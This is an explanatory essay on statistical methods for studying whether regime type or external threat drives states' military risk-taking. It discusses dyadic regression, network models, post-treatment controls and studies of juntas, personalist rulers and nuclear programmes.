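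Some dangers don't come from a single rival. A new weapon, for example, may make every state less secure at once. Researchers often add year effects, which give each year its own baseline and so remove anything that raised or lowered the dispute rate everywhere, including shared pressure. In the invented table, high pressure adds 30 percentage points to the risk for constrained regimes and 35 for unconstrained ones. If every state moved from low to high pressure in the same year, the year effect would absorb the common rise, and the researcher could recover only the 5-point difference in pressure's effect between the regimes.

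Weeks's main model has no year effects, but leaving them out does not solve the problem, because the effects of systemic pressure are then mixed up with those of everything else that changed in the same year.

### Democracies with a common enemy

Year effects cannot control for a threat that affects some pairs of states differently from others. During the Cold War, the Soviet threat gave Western democracies a reason to avoid fighting each other, while setting them against communist states. A researcher studying those decades could easily attribute peace among the democracies to their form of government when the shared threat produced it.

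Farber and Gowa (1995), in *Common Interests or Common Polities?*, compared three periods. They found that democracies had fewer disputes with each other than other pairs of states did only after the Second World War. Before 1914 and between the world wars, democratic pairs went to war about as often as others, and before 1914 they had serious disputes short of war more often. Farber and Gowa attributed these changes to shifting interests, using alliances as the indicator of those interests. They found that the pattern of interests fitted the dispute rates in two of the three periods.

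The finding about wars before 1914 is weak evidence, because there were few democracies and wars are rare. Suppose war breaks out in one of every 1,000 pair-years. A sample of 1,000 democratic pair-years would then have a 37% chance of containing no war even if democracy had no effect, so neither a peaceful record nor a single war would be much evidence about that effect. The higher rate of lesser disputes is harder to dismiss, because they are more common.

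Oneal and Russett responded in *Is the liberal peace just an artifact of cold war interests?* (1999) with data on sixteen countries from 1870 to 1989. In *The Kantian Peace* (1999), which covers 1885 to 1992, they reported that the peaceful benefits they studied were not limited to the Cold War. Alliances are also an imperfect measure of interests. If democracies ally partly because they are democracies, some of the peace that Farber and Gowa credit to common interests is an effect of regime.

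Oneal and Russett also measured how democratic and economically interdependent the world was as a whole. When it was more so, the chance of a dispute fell for all pairs, including those that were neither democratic nor interdependent. Measuring the system directly is one way to study an influence that year effects would absorb. But such a measure has only one value per year, so there are at most 108 values for the period, even with thousands of pairs in each year. Anything else that changed slowly over the same century could explain the association.

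Peace between democracies is not evidence of how a democracy behaves towards a dangerous dictatorship. That peace depends on the regimes of both states, whereas the regime gap in risk-taking is the difference in the risks that democracies and dictatorships take against the same rival.

### Britain, Germany and Poland in 1939

Ordinary logistic regression also assumes that rows are independent of one another, given the variables in the equation. Cranmer and Desmarais (2015), in *A Critique of Dyadic Design*, tested this assumption against the events of 1939. Germany invaded Poland on 1 September, and Britain declared war on Germany two days later, giving the invasion as its main reason. A standard dyadic study treats the two conflicts as unrelated except through variables such as the states' regimes and relative power.

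Two events are independent if the chance of both is the product of their separate chances. Suppose Germany had a 2% chance of attacking Poland in a given year, and Britain had a 1% chance of fighting Germany. If the events were independent, both would happen in 0.02% of years. But if Britain fought only after an attack on Poland, and did so half the time, both would happen in 1% of years. The regression would understate the chance of both by a factor of fifty.

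Treating each pair separately also multiplies the number of wars. Cranmer and Desmarais note that the two world wars become more than 500 dyadic wars, over half of the twentieth century's total. Researchers can reduce the duplication by dropping states that joined a conflict already under way, but that would remove Britain's decision to go to war in 1939. Joining a war against a powerful rival is the kind of risk being studied.

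Dependence between pairs of states can lead researchers to find effects that don't exist, as well as to overstate the precision of their estimates. Cranmer and Desmarais simulated 500 networks of 25 states in which states tended to impose sanctions on targets that others had already sanctioned. They then tested a variable that had no effect on sanctions but was correlated with them through this tendency. At the usual thresholds for statistical significance, dyadic regression wrongly found an effect about 10 to 15 percentage points more often than a network model that included the tendency. A network model that assumed the wrong kind of dependence did no better than the regression.

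Cranmer and Desmarais allow one exception that could help in studying state risk-taking. If each decision depends only on what other states did in earlier periods, a logistic regression can include those earlier actions as ordinary variables. For example, a researcher could record whether the target had recently attacked one of the first state's allies. But yearly data are too coarse for 1939, because the invasion and the British declaration of war fall in the same year. Weekly or monthly data would preserve the order of events.

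### What larger standard errors change

A dataset with a million rows may contain evidence about only a few dozen regimes. Saddam Hussein's Iraq, paired with 150 other states from 1979 to 1999, would supply 3,150 rows, all describing one government. Many researchers, including Weeks, cluster their standard errors by pair, which allows rows for the same two states to be related across years. But clustering by pair still treats Iraq's conduct towards Iran as unrelated to its conduct towards Kuwait.

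Carlson, Incerti and Aronow (2023), in *Dyadic Clustering in International Relations*, applied a correction that allows any two pairs with a member in common to be related. They illustrate the problem with the average of two trade flows, one between the United States and Britain and one between the United States and France. The variance of the average is:

¼(V₁ + V₂) + ½·Cov

V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the two flows, and Cov is their covariance, which measures how far they move together. If we assume the flows are independent, we drop the last term. For example, if each variance is 4 and the covariance is 2, the true variance is 3 and the standard error is 1.73. Assuming independence, we would calculate 2 and 1.41.

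For a whole dataset of N states, the correction combines several simpler estimates:

V = (V₁ + V₂ + … + V_N) − V_pair − (N − 2)·V₀

In this formula, each numbered V allows all rows containing a particular state to be related. V_pair allows only rows for the same pair to be related, and V₀ treats all rows as unrelated. Subtracting the last two terms removes what the sum in brackets counts more than once.

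Carlson and colleagues reanalysed 22 studies published in *International Organization* between January 2014 and January 2020, covering 691 estimates of the effects central to those studies. The corrected standard errors were on average 1.74 times the published ones, and about two-thirds of the statistically significant findings remained significant. In the 11 studies of security, the corrected standard errors were on average 1.51 times the published ones, and about three-quarters of the significant findings remained so. In one of these, a study of revolution and conflict by Jeff Colgan and Jessica Weeks, all 24 estimates remained significant.

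*Strongmen and Straw Men* appeared in a different journal and was not part of the reanalysis. If its standard errors also grew by a factor of 1.51, the results for bosses and strongmen would remain clearly significant, and the result for juntas would be barely significant. Machines would no longer be distinguishable from democracies, which is still consistent with Weeks's claim that machines were no more belligerent than democracies.

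The correction ignores links between pairs that share no member, so Carlson and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound on the problem. Widening the intervals also leaves the coefficients unchanged, so it doesn't remove bias caused by a threat or an alliance commitment that the study missed.

Paul Diehl and Thorin Wright argue in *A conditional defense of the dyadic approach* (2016) that every choice of unit simplifies the world, and that an interaction between two actors remains a useful simplification for many questions about conflict. In their view, researchers should choose it because it suits their theory. This is a reasonable defence of comparing how different regimes treat a given rival, but it is much less persuasive for a crisis like 1939, in which Britain's choice depended on what Germany did to a third state.

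### Network models and the missing regime effect

Network models keep the pairs but estimate some of the links between them. *Taking Dyads Seriously* uses one called the additive and multiplicative effects model. In simplified form, the tendency of state i to start a dispute with state j is:

θᵢⱼ = βXᵢⱼ + aᵢ + bⱼ + uᵢᵀDvⱼ + εᵢⱼ

The first term contains the usual variables, such as regime and distance. The second term, aᵢ, is how much more often state i starts disputes with anybody than those variables predict, and bⱼ is how often others start disputes with state j. The product uᵢᵀDvⱼ captures hidden similarities between states, such as when two allies tend to fight the same opponents. The error term εᵢⱼ can be correlated with εⱼᵢ because states often retaliate.

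*Taking Dyads Seriously* tested its network model on 1,000 simulated datasets in which an unobserved similarity between states affected the outcome. The 95% intervals from ordinary regression contained the true value at most 1.7% of the time, compared with at least 93% for the network model. However, the unobserved similarity was unrelated to the variable of interest. According to the appendix, estimation becomes harder when the two are correlated. Regime type and an unmeasured threat may well be correlated in this way.

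When the network model is applied to Weeks's data, none of the four regime types differs clearly from democracies. The coefficient for strongmen fell from 0.832 to 0.04, and the one for machines rose from −0.459 to almost zero. The paper concludes that the estimates of regime effects are too imprecise to support any inference.

Imprecision does not seem to be the main reason, because the estimate for strongmen shrank far more than its standard error. The network model uses a different scale (probit), on which coefficients for events this rare are about a third as large as in logistic regression. The standard error fell from 0.132 to 0.044, which is what the change of scale alone would produce. Even at the top of the new 95% interval, a strongman's odds of starting a dispute would be only about 1.5 times a democracy's, compared with Weeks's estimate of 2.3.

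Weeks's result may have been spurious, and countries such as Iraq may have been belligerent for reasons unrelated to their regimes. Or the network model may have absorbed the regime effect, because it gives each country one fixed tendency to start disputes for the whole period. If a country had the same kind of regime for most of that time, the model has little information to separate the regime's effect from the country's. The hidden similarities could also absorb regime effects, since the model grouped Iraq, Syria, Libya and North Korea together, and all four were boss regimes.

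The other coefficients give some support to this second explanation. The effect of sharing a border, a property of the pair, was about the same after allowing for the change of scale. But the coefficient for the first state's military capabilities, which also differ mainly between countries, fell from 5.234 to 0.044, and the coefficient for the target's capabilities changed sign, from 6.34 to −0.938. Capabilities are the model's closest measure of systemic pressure, and their estimated effects were as unstable as those of regime.

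Absorption may also explain why a related finding held up. Reiter and Stam (2003) found that personalist dictatorships were especially likely to start disputes with democracies, but not the reverse, and *Taking Dyads Seriously* confirmed this. A country's fixed tendency to start disputes applies to all its targets, so it cannot explain why the country targets democracies in particular.

The network model predicted disputes better than Weeks's regression. On a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards finding the rare disputes without false alarms, it scored 0.16 and the regression scored 0.09. But the test withheld randomly chosen observations, so the model had usually been trained on the same countries in other years. Its success shows that countries have persistent patterns of conflict, but not whether their regimes cause them. Countries that changed regime would be more informative, but relying on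 them may leave little data, as the debate over fixed effects, which also give each country or pair its own baseline, shows.

Researchers can also model the links between pairs directly. In *Ties That Bias in International Conflict*, Gartzke and Gleditsch (2021) treat alliances and geographical proximity as specific routes by which conflict spreads, and object that purely technical corrections discard relevant information. For Britain in 1939, this would mean including its guarantee to Poland as a variable instead of attributing the war to a general British or German tendency. A researcher could then estimate how much such a commitment raises the chance of war, and compare states with similar commitments but different regimes.

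## Deciding whether to control for threat

A researcher would normally add a measure of foreign threat to the regression to compare regimes under similar pressure. This improves the estimate of the regime's effect if threats bring certain kinds of regime to power, but it can make the estimate worse if certain regimes make enemies. The regression output looks alike in both cases, so the researcher needs other evidence about whether the threat or the regime came first.

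### Two diagrams that fit the same data

In a causal diagram, an arrow means that one thing influences another. Imagine a country with hostile neighbours that builds a large army, whose officers then seize power. The country later takes risks partly because of its neighbours and partly because of its officers:

```
threat → regime → risk-taking
threat → risk-taking
```

Threat is a confounder here. A study that leaves it out will credit the regime with some of the work of pressure.

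Now imagine a dictator who seizes power in a quiet region and bullies the neighbours until they arm against the country:

```
regime → threat → risk-taking
regime → risk-taking
```

When a regime has made the enemies that threaten it, threat is a consequence of the regime and therefore a post-treatment control. Adding it to the regression removes the part of the regime's effect on risk-taking that passes through those enemies.

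Controlling for threat can roughly halve the measured gap between regimes. In the invented table, constrained regimes gamble in 10% of decisions under low pressure and 40% under high pressure, while unconstrained regimes gamble in 20% and 55%. Suppose the sample has equal numbers of constrained and unconstrained states, and that 30% of the constrained states and 70% of the unconstrained states face high pressure. Constrained states then gamble in 19% of decisions overall and unconstrained states in 44.5%, a gap of 25.5 points. Among states under the same pressure, the gap is 10 points when pressure is low and 15 when it is high, or 12.5 on average.

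If the threats came first, the regime's effect is 12.5 points and the other 13 are due to systemic pressure. If the regimes provoked the threats, removing the constraint on a leader adds the full 25.5 points, 13 of them by provoking threats. More data of the same kind would not show which case is true, because both diagrams predict exactly these rates.

The override claim is about the regime gap at a given level of pressure, so the total of 25.5 points is not a test of it. But the total is the right figure for estimating how much danger another unconstrained ruler would bring, because that danger includes the ruler's new enemies.

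### How a control can create a false tie

Controlling for threats that the regime provoked can mislead even a researcher who wants the regime gap at a given level of pressure. Suppose half of all states live in dangerous neighbourhoods and half in calm ones, and that constrained and unconstrained regimes are equally common in each. Constrained regimes gamble 10% of the time in calm neighbourhoods and 30% in dangerous ones. Unconstrained regimes gamble 20% and 40% of the time, so the true regime gap is 10 percentage points in both. Every state in a dangerous neighbourhood has a rival. In calm neighbourhoods, constrained regimes have no rival, but unconstrained regimes create one by picking a quarrel.

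A researcher who knows which states have rivals but not which live in dangerous neighbourhoods might compare only the states with rivals. The constrained ones all live in dangerous neighbourhoods, so they gamble 30% of the time. The unconstrained ones are split evenly between calm and dangerous neighbourhoods, so they also gamble 30% of the time. The gap disappears because the constrained states face more danger, but the researcher could wrongly conclude that rivalry overrides regime.

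This is called collider bias because the arrows from regime and neighbourhood meet at rivalry. With other numbers, the bias could widen the gap instead of closing it, so adding a post-treatment control is not a cautious choice.

### Evidence that threats shape regimes

Kim (2016), in *Are Military Regimes Really Belligerent?*, traces the idea that foreign danger produces authoritarian government back to the German historian Otto Hintze. In Hintze's account, states that feared invasion needed large standing armies and strong central governments to pay for them. William Thompson argued in 1996 that research on democracy and peace may have the order backwards, with peaceful surroundings coming before democracy.

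*The Territorial Peace* (Gibler 2012) developed this into a theory about borders. When a neighbour threatens a country's territory, the government's opponents rally behind the leader, who can use the opportunity to gain lasting powers. The army also grows, which makes repression easier. Countries with settled borders can keep smaller armies and spread power more widely. After controlling for border relationships, Gibler found that neighbouring democracies were no less likely than other neighbours to start disputes with each other. That result concerns peace between democracies, not the regime gap, but it shows that controlling for threat can remove a well-known regime effect.

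The order of events supports the theory. *The Cart and the Horse Redux* (*British Journal of Political Science*, 2016) found that almost all pairs of neighbouring states settled their borders before both became democracies. Gibler and Owsiak (2018), in *Democracy and the Settlement of International Borders, 1919 to 2001*, found little evidence that democracies were more likely than other regimes to settle their borders. Democracy is therefore unlikely to have produced the settled borders, but this doesn't prove that settled borders produced democracy, since growing wealth, for example, could encourage both.

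Gibler and Tir (2010), in *Settled Borders and Regime Type*, conceded that research had generally failed to find systematic support for the idea that external threats determine regime type. They suspected that researchers had confused the absence of conflict with a more positive kind of peace, so they studied peaceful transfers of territory instead.

White (2016), in *Crises and Crisis Generations*, argued that major international crises make armies more professional and less political, both immediately and over the long term. An acute crisis might therefore make military rule less likely, while a border dispute lasting decades might make it more likely. A study that counted both as "threat" might find no effect.

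There is also evidence that regimes can create threats. *Making it Personal* (Way and Weeks 2012) cites studies in which personalist dictatorships became involved in more conflicts because of their form of government. Kim admits that military rulers may start rivalries with their neighbours to strengthen their own hold on power. Both effects could occur in the same country. A border threat in the 1950s might help bring officers to power in the 1960s, and their attacks might make a new enemy in the 1970s. Whether to control for threat therefore depends on which threat and which kind of regime the study is about.

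### Military rule and territorial rivals

Kim tested whether threat could explain the finding that military dictatorships start more disputes than civilian ones. The study used Weeks's four labels: machines and juntas, whose insiders can punish the leader, and bosses and strongmen, who face no such check. But it assigned those labels using different data. It counted Gaddafi's Libya as a strongman regime, for example, while Weeks counted it as a boss regime. It also counted Egypt from 1953 to 2008 as a junta, because the army held real power there alongside a party and a dominant leader.

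Kim first tested whether threat produces juntas. Countries with a territorial rival in the previous year were about three times as likely to acquire a new junta as countries with no rivals when he identified rivals by repeated disputes, and about twice as likely when he identified them by perceptions. Rivalries over other issues made no clear difference. These estimates come from about 50 new juntas, a respectable number for this field.

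Territorial rivalry had no clear link with new boss regimes. But the data contained fewer than 30 of these, and the 95% interval for the dispute-based measure runs from less than half to nearly three times the odds. Threat may therefore help produce bosses too, even though this test couldn't detect it.

The second step was a regression on 849,862 directed dyad-years from 1946 to 2000. Kim estimated how likely each regime was to start a militarized dispute, first with no control for rivalry, then with territorial rivalries, and then with rivalries of every kind. These are the coefficients in log-odds, relative to a democracy:

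| Regime | No rivalry control | Territorial rivalries | All rivalries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junta | 0.589 | 0.528 | 0.270 |
| Machine | 0.210 | 0.296 | 0.313 |
| Strongman | 0.612 | 0.614 | 0.110 |
| Boss | 0.934 | 1.009 | 0.870 |

Without a control for rivalry, juntas were significantly more belligerent than machines (p = 0.02). The difference was no longer significant when the model included territorial rivalries (p = 0.19) or all rivalries (p = 0.80). Bosses were the most belligerent regimes in every model. Kim concluded that military regimes start more disputes because they are in more dangerous places, not because officers or their institutions are inherently aggressive. The abstract of the published version, *Are Military Regimes Really Belligerent?* (Kim 2018), keeps this conclusion.

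The middle column is the fairest test of this argument because the theory is about territory. In that column, the odds that a junta started a dispute were still 1.26 times those of a machine, down from 1.46. The p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.9 to 1.8. That range includes the original estimate, so territorial rivalry may have explained much of the difference or very little.

The junta coefficient fell by 0.061 when Kim controlled for territorial rivalries, and by a further 0.258 when Kim replaced that control with one for rivalries of every kind in the last column. The strongman coefficient fell only with this second control. The strongest evidence for a theory about territory therefore comes from a control that also includes rivalries over other issues.

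### When the control contains the outcome

One of Kim's two rivalry measures counts a pair of states as rivals if they had at least three militarized disputes over the same set of issues. In the last column of the regression, this kind of rivalry multiplied the odds of a militarized dispute by about 49, while rivalry as perceived by decision makers multiplied them by only 1.5. The first figure is so large partly because the measure is based on disputes, which are also what the regression predicts.

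Suppose there is no outside threat, but each junta has a 10% chance of starting a dispute with its neighbour every year, and each machine has a 5% chance. To control for threat, a researcher observes both for twenty years and labels a pair as rivals if it had three or more disputes. About 32% of the juntas and 8% of the machines will be labelled rivals by chance.

Among the rivals, juntas start disputes in 17.9% of years and machines in 16.2%. Among the others, the rates are 6.2% and 4.1%. Juntas are actually twice as belligerent as machines, but they look only 1.1 times as belligerent among rivals and 1.5 times among the rest. The researcher might conclude that rivalry explains most of the difference, even though the regime created every rivalry in this example.

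This problem probably does not account for Kim's whole result. If the control merely hid belligerence, it should have hidden that of bosses too, but their coefficient hardly moved. This could be because bosses spread their disputes over many opponents, so fewer of their pairs reached three disputes. The simpler reading is that juntas and strongmen had at least some of their disputes because their neighbours were more dangerous than those of bosses.

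Two of Kim's other tests give further reason to doubt the original difference between juntas and machines. When he analyzed disputes in which a state tried to change the status quo, whoever moved first, juntas did not differ clearly from machines even before he controlled for rivalry (p = 0.25). They also did not differ clearly when he counted each country's disputes per year instead of using pairs of countries.

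The difference also disappeared when he gave each pair of states its own baseline tendency to fight, again without controlling for rivalry. A lasting territorial threat could be part of that baseline, but so could any other lasting feature of the pair. These results are better evidence that the estimate of juntas' extra belligerence was fragile than that threat caused the belligerence.

The result for bosses was much more robust. They were the most belligerent group in every model of pairs of states, with and without rivalries, and under both definitions of who started a dispute. Kim estimated that they were about three times as likely as democracies, and six times as likely as monarchies, to start one.

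### Territorial disputes and the rest

If territorial threats explain why juntas fight, juntas should start more disputes than machines over territory but not over other issues. If the reason is instead that officers are more willing to use force, juntas should start more disputes of both kinds. Kim tested this by modeling territorial and non-territorial disputes separately.

| Disputes | Rivalry control | Junta | Machine | p-value for the difference |
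|---|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial | None | 0.604 | −0.472 | below 0.01 |
| Territorial | Territorial rivalries | 0.286 | 0.056 | 0.40 |
| Other | None | 0.602 | 0.327 | 0.13 |
| Other | Territorial rivalries | 0.622 | 0.367 | 0.20 |

The pattern fits the prediction. Juntas were nearly three times as likely as machines to start a territorial dispute. Controlling for territorial rivalries removed most of that difference but barely changed the results for other disputes. Kim also used this check to test another explanation, that countries with few restraints on violence are more likely both to fall under military rule and to fight. If so, juntas should have been more belligerent whatever the issue.

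But the junta coefficient is almost identical in the two rows without a control, at 0.604 and 0.602. Compared with democracies, juntas had about 1.8 times the odds of starting either kind of dispute. Machines, by contrast, started fewer territorial disputes than democracies and more disputes of other kinds. The check is therefore as much evidence about why party dictatorships left borders alone as about why juntas fought over them. It is also consistent with the idea that officers are readier to use force in general, since juntas were more belligerent than democracies in both kinds of dispute.

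*The Initiation of Interstate Armed Conflicts and Military Rule*, an article in a journal of RUDN University, likewise reports that military rulers started conflicts where a territorial dispute already existed. It also reports that military dictators started conflicts more often than juntas did, which it attributes to the checks fellow officers place on a junta's leader. Territorial disputes may therefore explain where military rulers start conflicts, and limits on the leader may affect how often they do so.

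### Nuclear weapons without a rivalry control

Way and Weeks made the opposite choice from Kim when they studied which governments try to build nuclear weapons. Many earlier studies had found that regime type hardly mattered. Way and Weeks thought this was partly because those studies grouped all dictatorships together when comparing them with democracies, and partly because the studies used the wrong controls.

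They expected personalist dictators to be especially keen on nuclear weapons. Such leaders often fear a foreign attempt to overthrow them, but they also fear that a capable conventional army could stage a coup. A nuclear programme gives the new power to scientists, who are less able than generals to turn on the leader. Personalist dictators also have few colleagues who could object to the cost or to sanctions.

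Way and Weeks explain the problem of post-treatment controls with an example from labour economics. Controlling for occupation would be a mistake in a study of how much education raises earnings, because education helps people enter better-paid occupations. Comparing graduates and non-graduates in the same job would leave out that benefit. Similarly, if personalist dictators start more conflicts, controlling for conflicts or rivalries would leave out part of the effect of personalist rule.

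They therefore measured the security environment by the number of neighbouring states, including those separated by less than 25 miles of sea. This number is not a result of the regime, but it is such a crude measure of danger that some confounding may remain.

Before any controls, personalist regimes were pursuing nuclear weapons in 7% of their years and other regimes in 2.1%, according to Singh and Way's list of nuclear programmes. By Jo and Gartzke's list, the rates were 5.4% and 2.7%. The lists disagree about several countries. For instance, only Singh and Way count Egypt and Libya, and only Jo and Gartzke count Sweden and Yugoslavia as having full programmes.

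The regressions gave larger differences. Among countries with economies big enough to make a nuclear weapons programme plausible, personalist regimes had 4.95 times the odds of pursuing nuclear weapons by Singh and Way's list and 6.11 times by Jo and Gartzke's. The simplest regression, with no economic variables, implies odds ratios of about 11 and 25.

Way and Weeks found that almost all of the fall in the ratios came from losing data, not from wealth being a confounder. The economic figures were missing for most years after 2000, including those of North Korea's first bomb and Libya's decision to give up its programme. When they ran the simple model on the smaller dataset, they got nearly the same result as with the extra controls. Such a large change from losing about nine years of data also shows that the estimates depend on very few countries.

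These odds ratios describe years spent pursuing weapons, so a government that works slowly affects them more. Libya, for example, spent 33 years on its programme without building a bomb. The regressions also control for the number of years since a country last pursued the weapons, which is partly a result of its earlier regime. Way and Weeks avoided the first problem, and much of the second, by studying only the start of each programme.

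They measured this with a hazard ratio, which here compares personalist and other regimes' chances of starting a programme in a given year, among countries that have not yet done so. Personalist regimes were 2.4 to 3.2 times as likely to start one, depending on the model and the list. But there were only 17 starts in one list and 15 in the other, and most of the estimates based on Jo and Gartzke's dates were not significant at the 5% level. The simplest model with Singh and Way's dates gave a ratio of 2.49, with a 95% interval of about 0.9 to 6.7. The direction of the difference is plausible, but its size is very uncertain.

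### Putting rivalry back

Way and Weeks also tried post-treatment measures of threat. They replaced the number of neighbours with three different lists of rivals in turn, and then with involvement in militarized disputes. If rivalry were the real reason why personalist dictators seek nuclear weapons, the coefficient on personalist rule should have fallen, but it rose slightly every time.

| Measure of the security environment | Singh and Way's dates | Jo and Gartzke's dates |
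|---|---|---|
| Number of neighbouring states | 2.37 | 3.26 |
| Bennett's list of enduring rivals | 2.55 | 3.47 |
| Goertz and Diehl's list of enduring rivals | 2.87 | 3.70 |
| Thompson's list of rivals | 2.81 | 3.61 |
| Involvement in militarized disputes | 2.81 | 3.81 |

The increases are small compared with the margin of error. The 95% interval for the 2.37 in the first row runs from about 1.1 to 3.6, so the table is not evidence that leaving out rivalry had made the regime effect look smaller. Each row also makes two changes at once, adding a measure of rivalry and dropping the number of neighbours. A model with both would have been more informative. Still, rivalry is unlikely to explain the association, since none of the four measures of it reduces the estimate.

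All these figures come from the January 2012 draft, and the published estimates may differ. The abstract of the final article, *Making It Personal* (Way and Weeks 2014), gives no coefficients, but it repeats the main finding and adds that the result holds for different lists of programmes and a range of models.

The total effect that Way and Weeks wanted includes the effect of pressure that the regime itself creates, so it does not measure the regime gap at a given level of pressure. They argue that personalist dictators invite foreign intervention through their aggression and their abuses at home, and then want nuclear weapons to prevent it. If a democracy somehow faced the same danger of foreign overthrow, it might want the weapons just as much. The rows with rivalry controls come closer to testing that possibility, but a list of rival states does not capture a leader's fear that a distant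 great power will remove the government.

### From a diagram to an estimate

Before running a regression, the researcher should draw the diagram for the particular regimes and threats in the study and date every variable. A country-level label such as "has a rival" is too crude, as Argentina's case shows. Argentina's quarrel with Chile over islands in the Beagle Channel was older than the junta that took power in 1976, so the quarrel is a suitable control. But the junta itself decided to prepare for an invasion in 1978, so a rivalry score that counts those preparations as threat would control for the behaviour under study.

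A good starting point is to control for the threats that existed just before each regime took power, along with geography and the power of neighbouring states at that time. When Saddam Hussein became president of Iraq in 1979, the country already had a long-standing rivalry with Iran. A study could compare his government with others that faced similar threats when they took power. It would not control for the American hostility that followed his invasion of Kuwait in 1990. This approach estimates the regime's total effect from the time it takes power, including any effect that comes through the enemies it makes.

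Estimating the gap at a given level of current pressure takes more work. In one method, the researcher first estimates how much current threat raises risk-taking, holding constant the regime and anything that might influence both threat and risk-taking, such as a dangerous neighbourhood. The researcher then subtracts that contribution from each state's result and compares the regimes using only controls that date from before they took power. In the example of the false tie, this could recover the true gap of 10 points, but only if the researcher had measured the neighbourhoods.

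Researchers should then publish the estimates with and without current threat, using exactly the same observations for both. Otherwise missing data may produce a change that looks like the effect of the control, as nearly happened with the nuclear programmes. They should also convert both results to percentage points, because adding a strong predictor to a logistic regression can change the other coefficients even if it is not a confounder. The meaning of each estimate depends on the diagram:

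| Estimate | If the threat is older than the regime | If the regime provoked the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Without a control for threat | Effect of the regime mixed with the effect of pressure | Total effect of the regime, including the enemies it makes |
| With a control for threat | Regime gap at a given level of threat | The part of the effect that does not pass through threat, if nothing unmeasured drives both threat and risk-taking |

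Sometimes controlling for threat barely changes the estimate. In Kim's data, a boss's odds of starting a dispute were 2.5 times a democracy's without a rivalry control and 2.4 times with all rivalries included. For juntas, the control lowered the ratio from 1.8 to 1.3, so anyone who wants to attribute juntas' disputes to military rule first has to show which of their rivalries began before the officers took over.

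## Testing whether the regime gap changes as threat changes

If the override claim is right, the regime gap should shrink as systemic pressure grows. Comparing threatened states with safe ones is a weak test, because the two groups also differ in wealth, geography and history. A better test is to follow the same states as threats rise and fall, and check whether threat changes behaviour more under one kind of regime than another.

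### The model

The usual model gives each state its own baseline, called a state fixed effect, and lets the effect of threat depend on the regime:

risk = αᵢ + β₁·threat + β₂·regime + β₃·(regime × threat) + ε

Here αᵢ is the baseline of state i, and regime is 1 if nobody can punish the leader and 0 if somebody can. A one-unit rise in threat increases risk-taking by β₁ in a constrained regime and by β₁ + β₃ in an unconstrained one. The regime gap at any level of threat is β₂ + β₃·threat. If we set threat to 0 for low pressure and 1 for high pressure in the invented table, β₁ is 30 percentage points, β₂ is 10 and β₃ is 5.

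The gap vanishes under pressure only if β₃ has the opposite sign to β₂ and is large enough to bring β₂ + β₃·threat close to zero at a level of threat that states face. Pressure merely matters more than regime only if β₁ times a realistic rise in threat exceeds the gap, whatever the sign of β₃. High pressure makes every regime too dangerous only if the predicted risk passes the tolerable limit for both regimes, and that risk depends on the baselines as well as the coefficients.

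Fixed effects make β₃ easier to estimate than β₂ because they subtract each state's average from its own results. If a constrained state gambles 10% of the time under low pressure and 40% under high pressure, its average is 25%, so its results become −15 and +15. An unconstrained state's 20% and 55% become −17.5 and +17.5. The subtraction preserves the difference between the 30-point and 35-point rises (β₃) but removes the 10-point gap under low pressure (β₂), which can then be estimated only from states that change regime.

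The override claim depends on how large the gap was initially, as well as how much it narrows under high threat. If high threat narrows the gap by 5 points, an initial gap of 5 points has vanished, but one of 20 points has only shrunk to 15. Researchers can hardly distinguish these cases in a sample where few states change regime.

### Military spending before 1914

Von Hagen-Jamar applied this design to military spending. The study's theory is that national security costs nothing when nobody threatens the country. A democratic government can then win more support by building schools or cutting taxes, so it should move money to the army only as danger grows. An autocrat who uses the military budget to buy officers' loyalty has to keep paying in safe years too.

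Von Hagen-Jamar describes the paper's data inconsistently. The period is given as 1951–1999 in one passage and 1816–1913 in another. The twentieth-century dates are probably a mistake, since the title and argument concern the nineteenth century. Von Hagen-Jamar also reports leaving out years when a state was at war, yet the main regression estimates the effect of war on spending.

That regression covers 1,795 country-years, and its outcome is the natural logarithm of military spending. It uses two measures of pressure, the combined capabilities of a state's rivals and the number of militarized disputes the state could expect that year. It also includes a baseline for each country, the previous year's spending, and controls such as population, estimated GDP and the capabilities of allies.

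| Measure of threat | Effect in autocracies | Extra effect in democracies | Total in democracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals' capabilities | 0.250 | −0.169 | 0.081 |
| Expected conflict | 0.001 | 0.399 | 0.400 |

A rise of 0.1 in the number of expected disputes raised a democracy's spending by about 4% in the same year and left an autocracy's unchanged. When a state's rivals gained another tenth of the world's capabilities, an autocracy spent 2.5% more and a democracy 0.8% more. These effects build up because each year's spending depends on the previous year's, with a coefficient of 0.851. If the higher threat lasted, the model implies that the democracy's 4% would grow to about 31% and the autocracy's 2.5% to about 18%.

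The gap between democracies and autocracies in log spending, for a country at peace, is therefore:

gap = 0.089 − 0.169·(rivals' capabilities) + 0.399·(expected conflict)

With no threat of either kind, democracies spent about 9% more than non-democracies. The gap narrowed as rivals grew stronger, and would reach zero if a state's rivals together held 53% of the world's capabilities. That is possible only for a state with several great powers as rivals. The gap widened as conflict became more likely. The regression therefore gives some support to the override claim if pressure means having powerful rivals, but contradicts it if pressure means a high chance of fighting.

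The result for expected conflict is more robust than the result for rivals' capabilities. The extra effect of expected conflict in democracies has a 95% interval of about 0.14 to 0.65, and it remained positive and significant when von Hagen-Jamar measured spending as a share of GDP. The interval for rivals' capabilities runs from about −0.33 to −0.01, and the difference between regimes disappeared with that measure.

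Von Hagen-Jamar suggests that voters punish leaders for visible failures. The public notices a war but may not notice a gradual change in the balance of power, so a democratic leader has more reason to prepare for war. This explains why democracies reacted little to strong rivals, but not why autocracies reacted more. The theory had predicted that autocratic spending would depend less on the security environment than democratic spending does, but the result by this measure was the opposite.

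The pattern may also arise partly because both measures are in the same regression. The coefficient on rivals' capabilities is therefore the effect of stronger rivals when the likelihood of conflict stays the same. If stronger rivals usually make conflict more likely, democracies may respond to them for that reason, and this response would appear in the coefficient on expected conflict instead. Running the regression with one measure at a time would show whether this matters.

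The 9% baseline is also doubtful. It depends on the few countries that became or stopped being democracies in the period, and von Hagen-Jamar suspects that it reflects growth in their governments' capacity rather than democracy itself. In the paper's main results, unthreatened democracies spent more than autocracies in the model of log spending and about the same in the model of spending as a share of GDP. These results do not support the paper's conclusion that democracies spend less when nobody threatens them.

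Military spending does not measure risk-taking, so even a well-supported finding about spending would not settle the override claim. The study is more useful for showing that the sign of β₃ can depend on how the researcher measures threat.

### States that respond differently to the same threat

A single pooled regression can give the wrong sign for β₃ if states with the same kind of regime differ in how strongly they respond to threat. *Estimating Interaction Effects with Panel Data* (Muris and Wacker, 2022) compares pooled regression with a two-step method that first estimates the effect of threat separately for each state, then checks whether those effects differ by regime.

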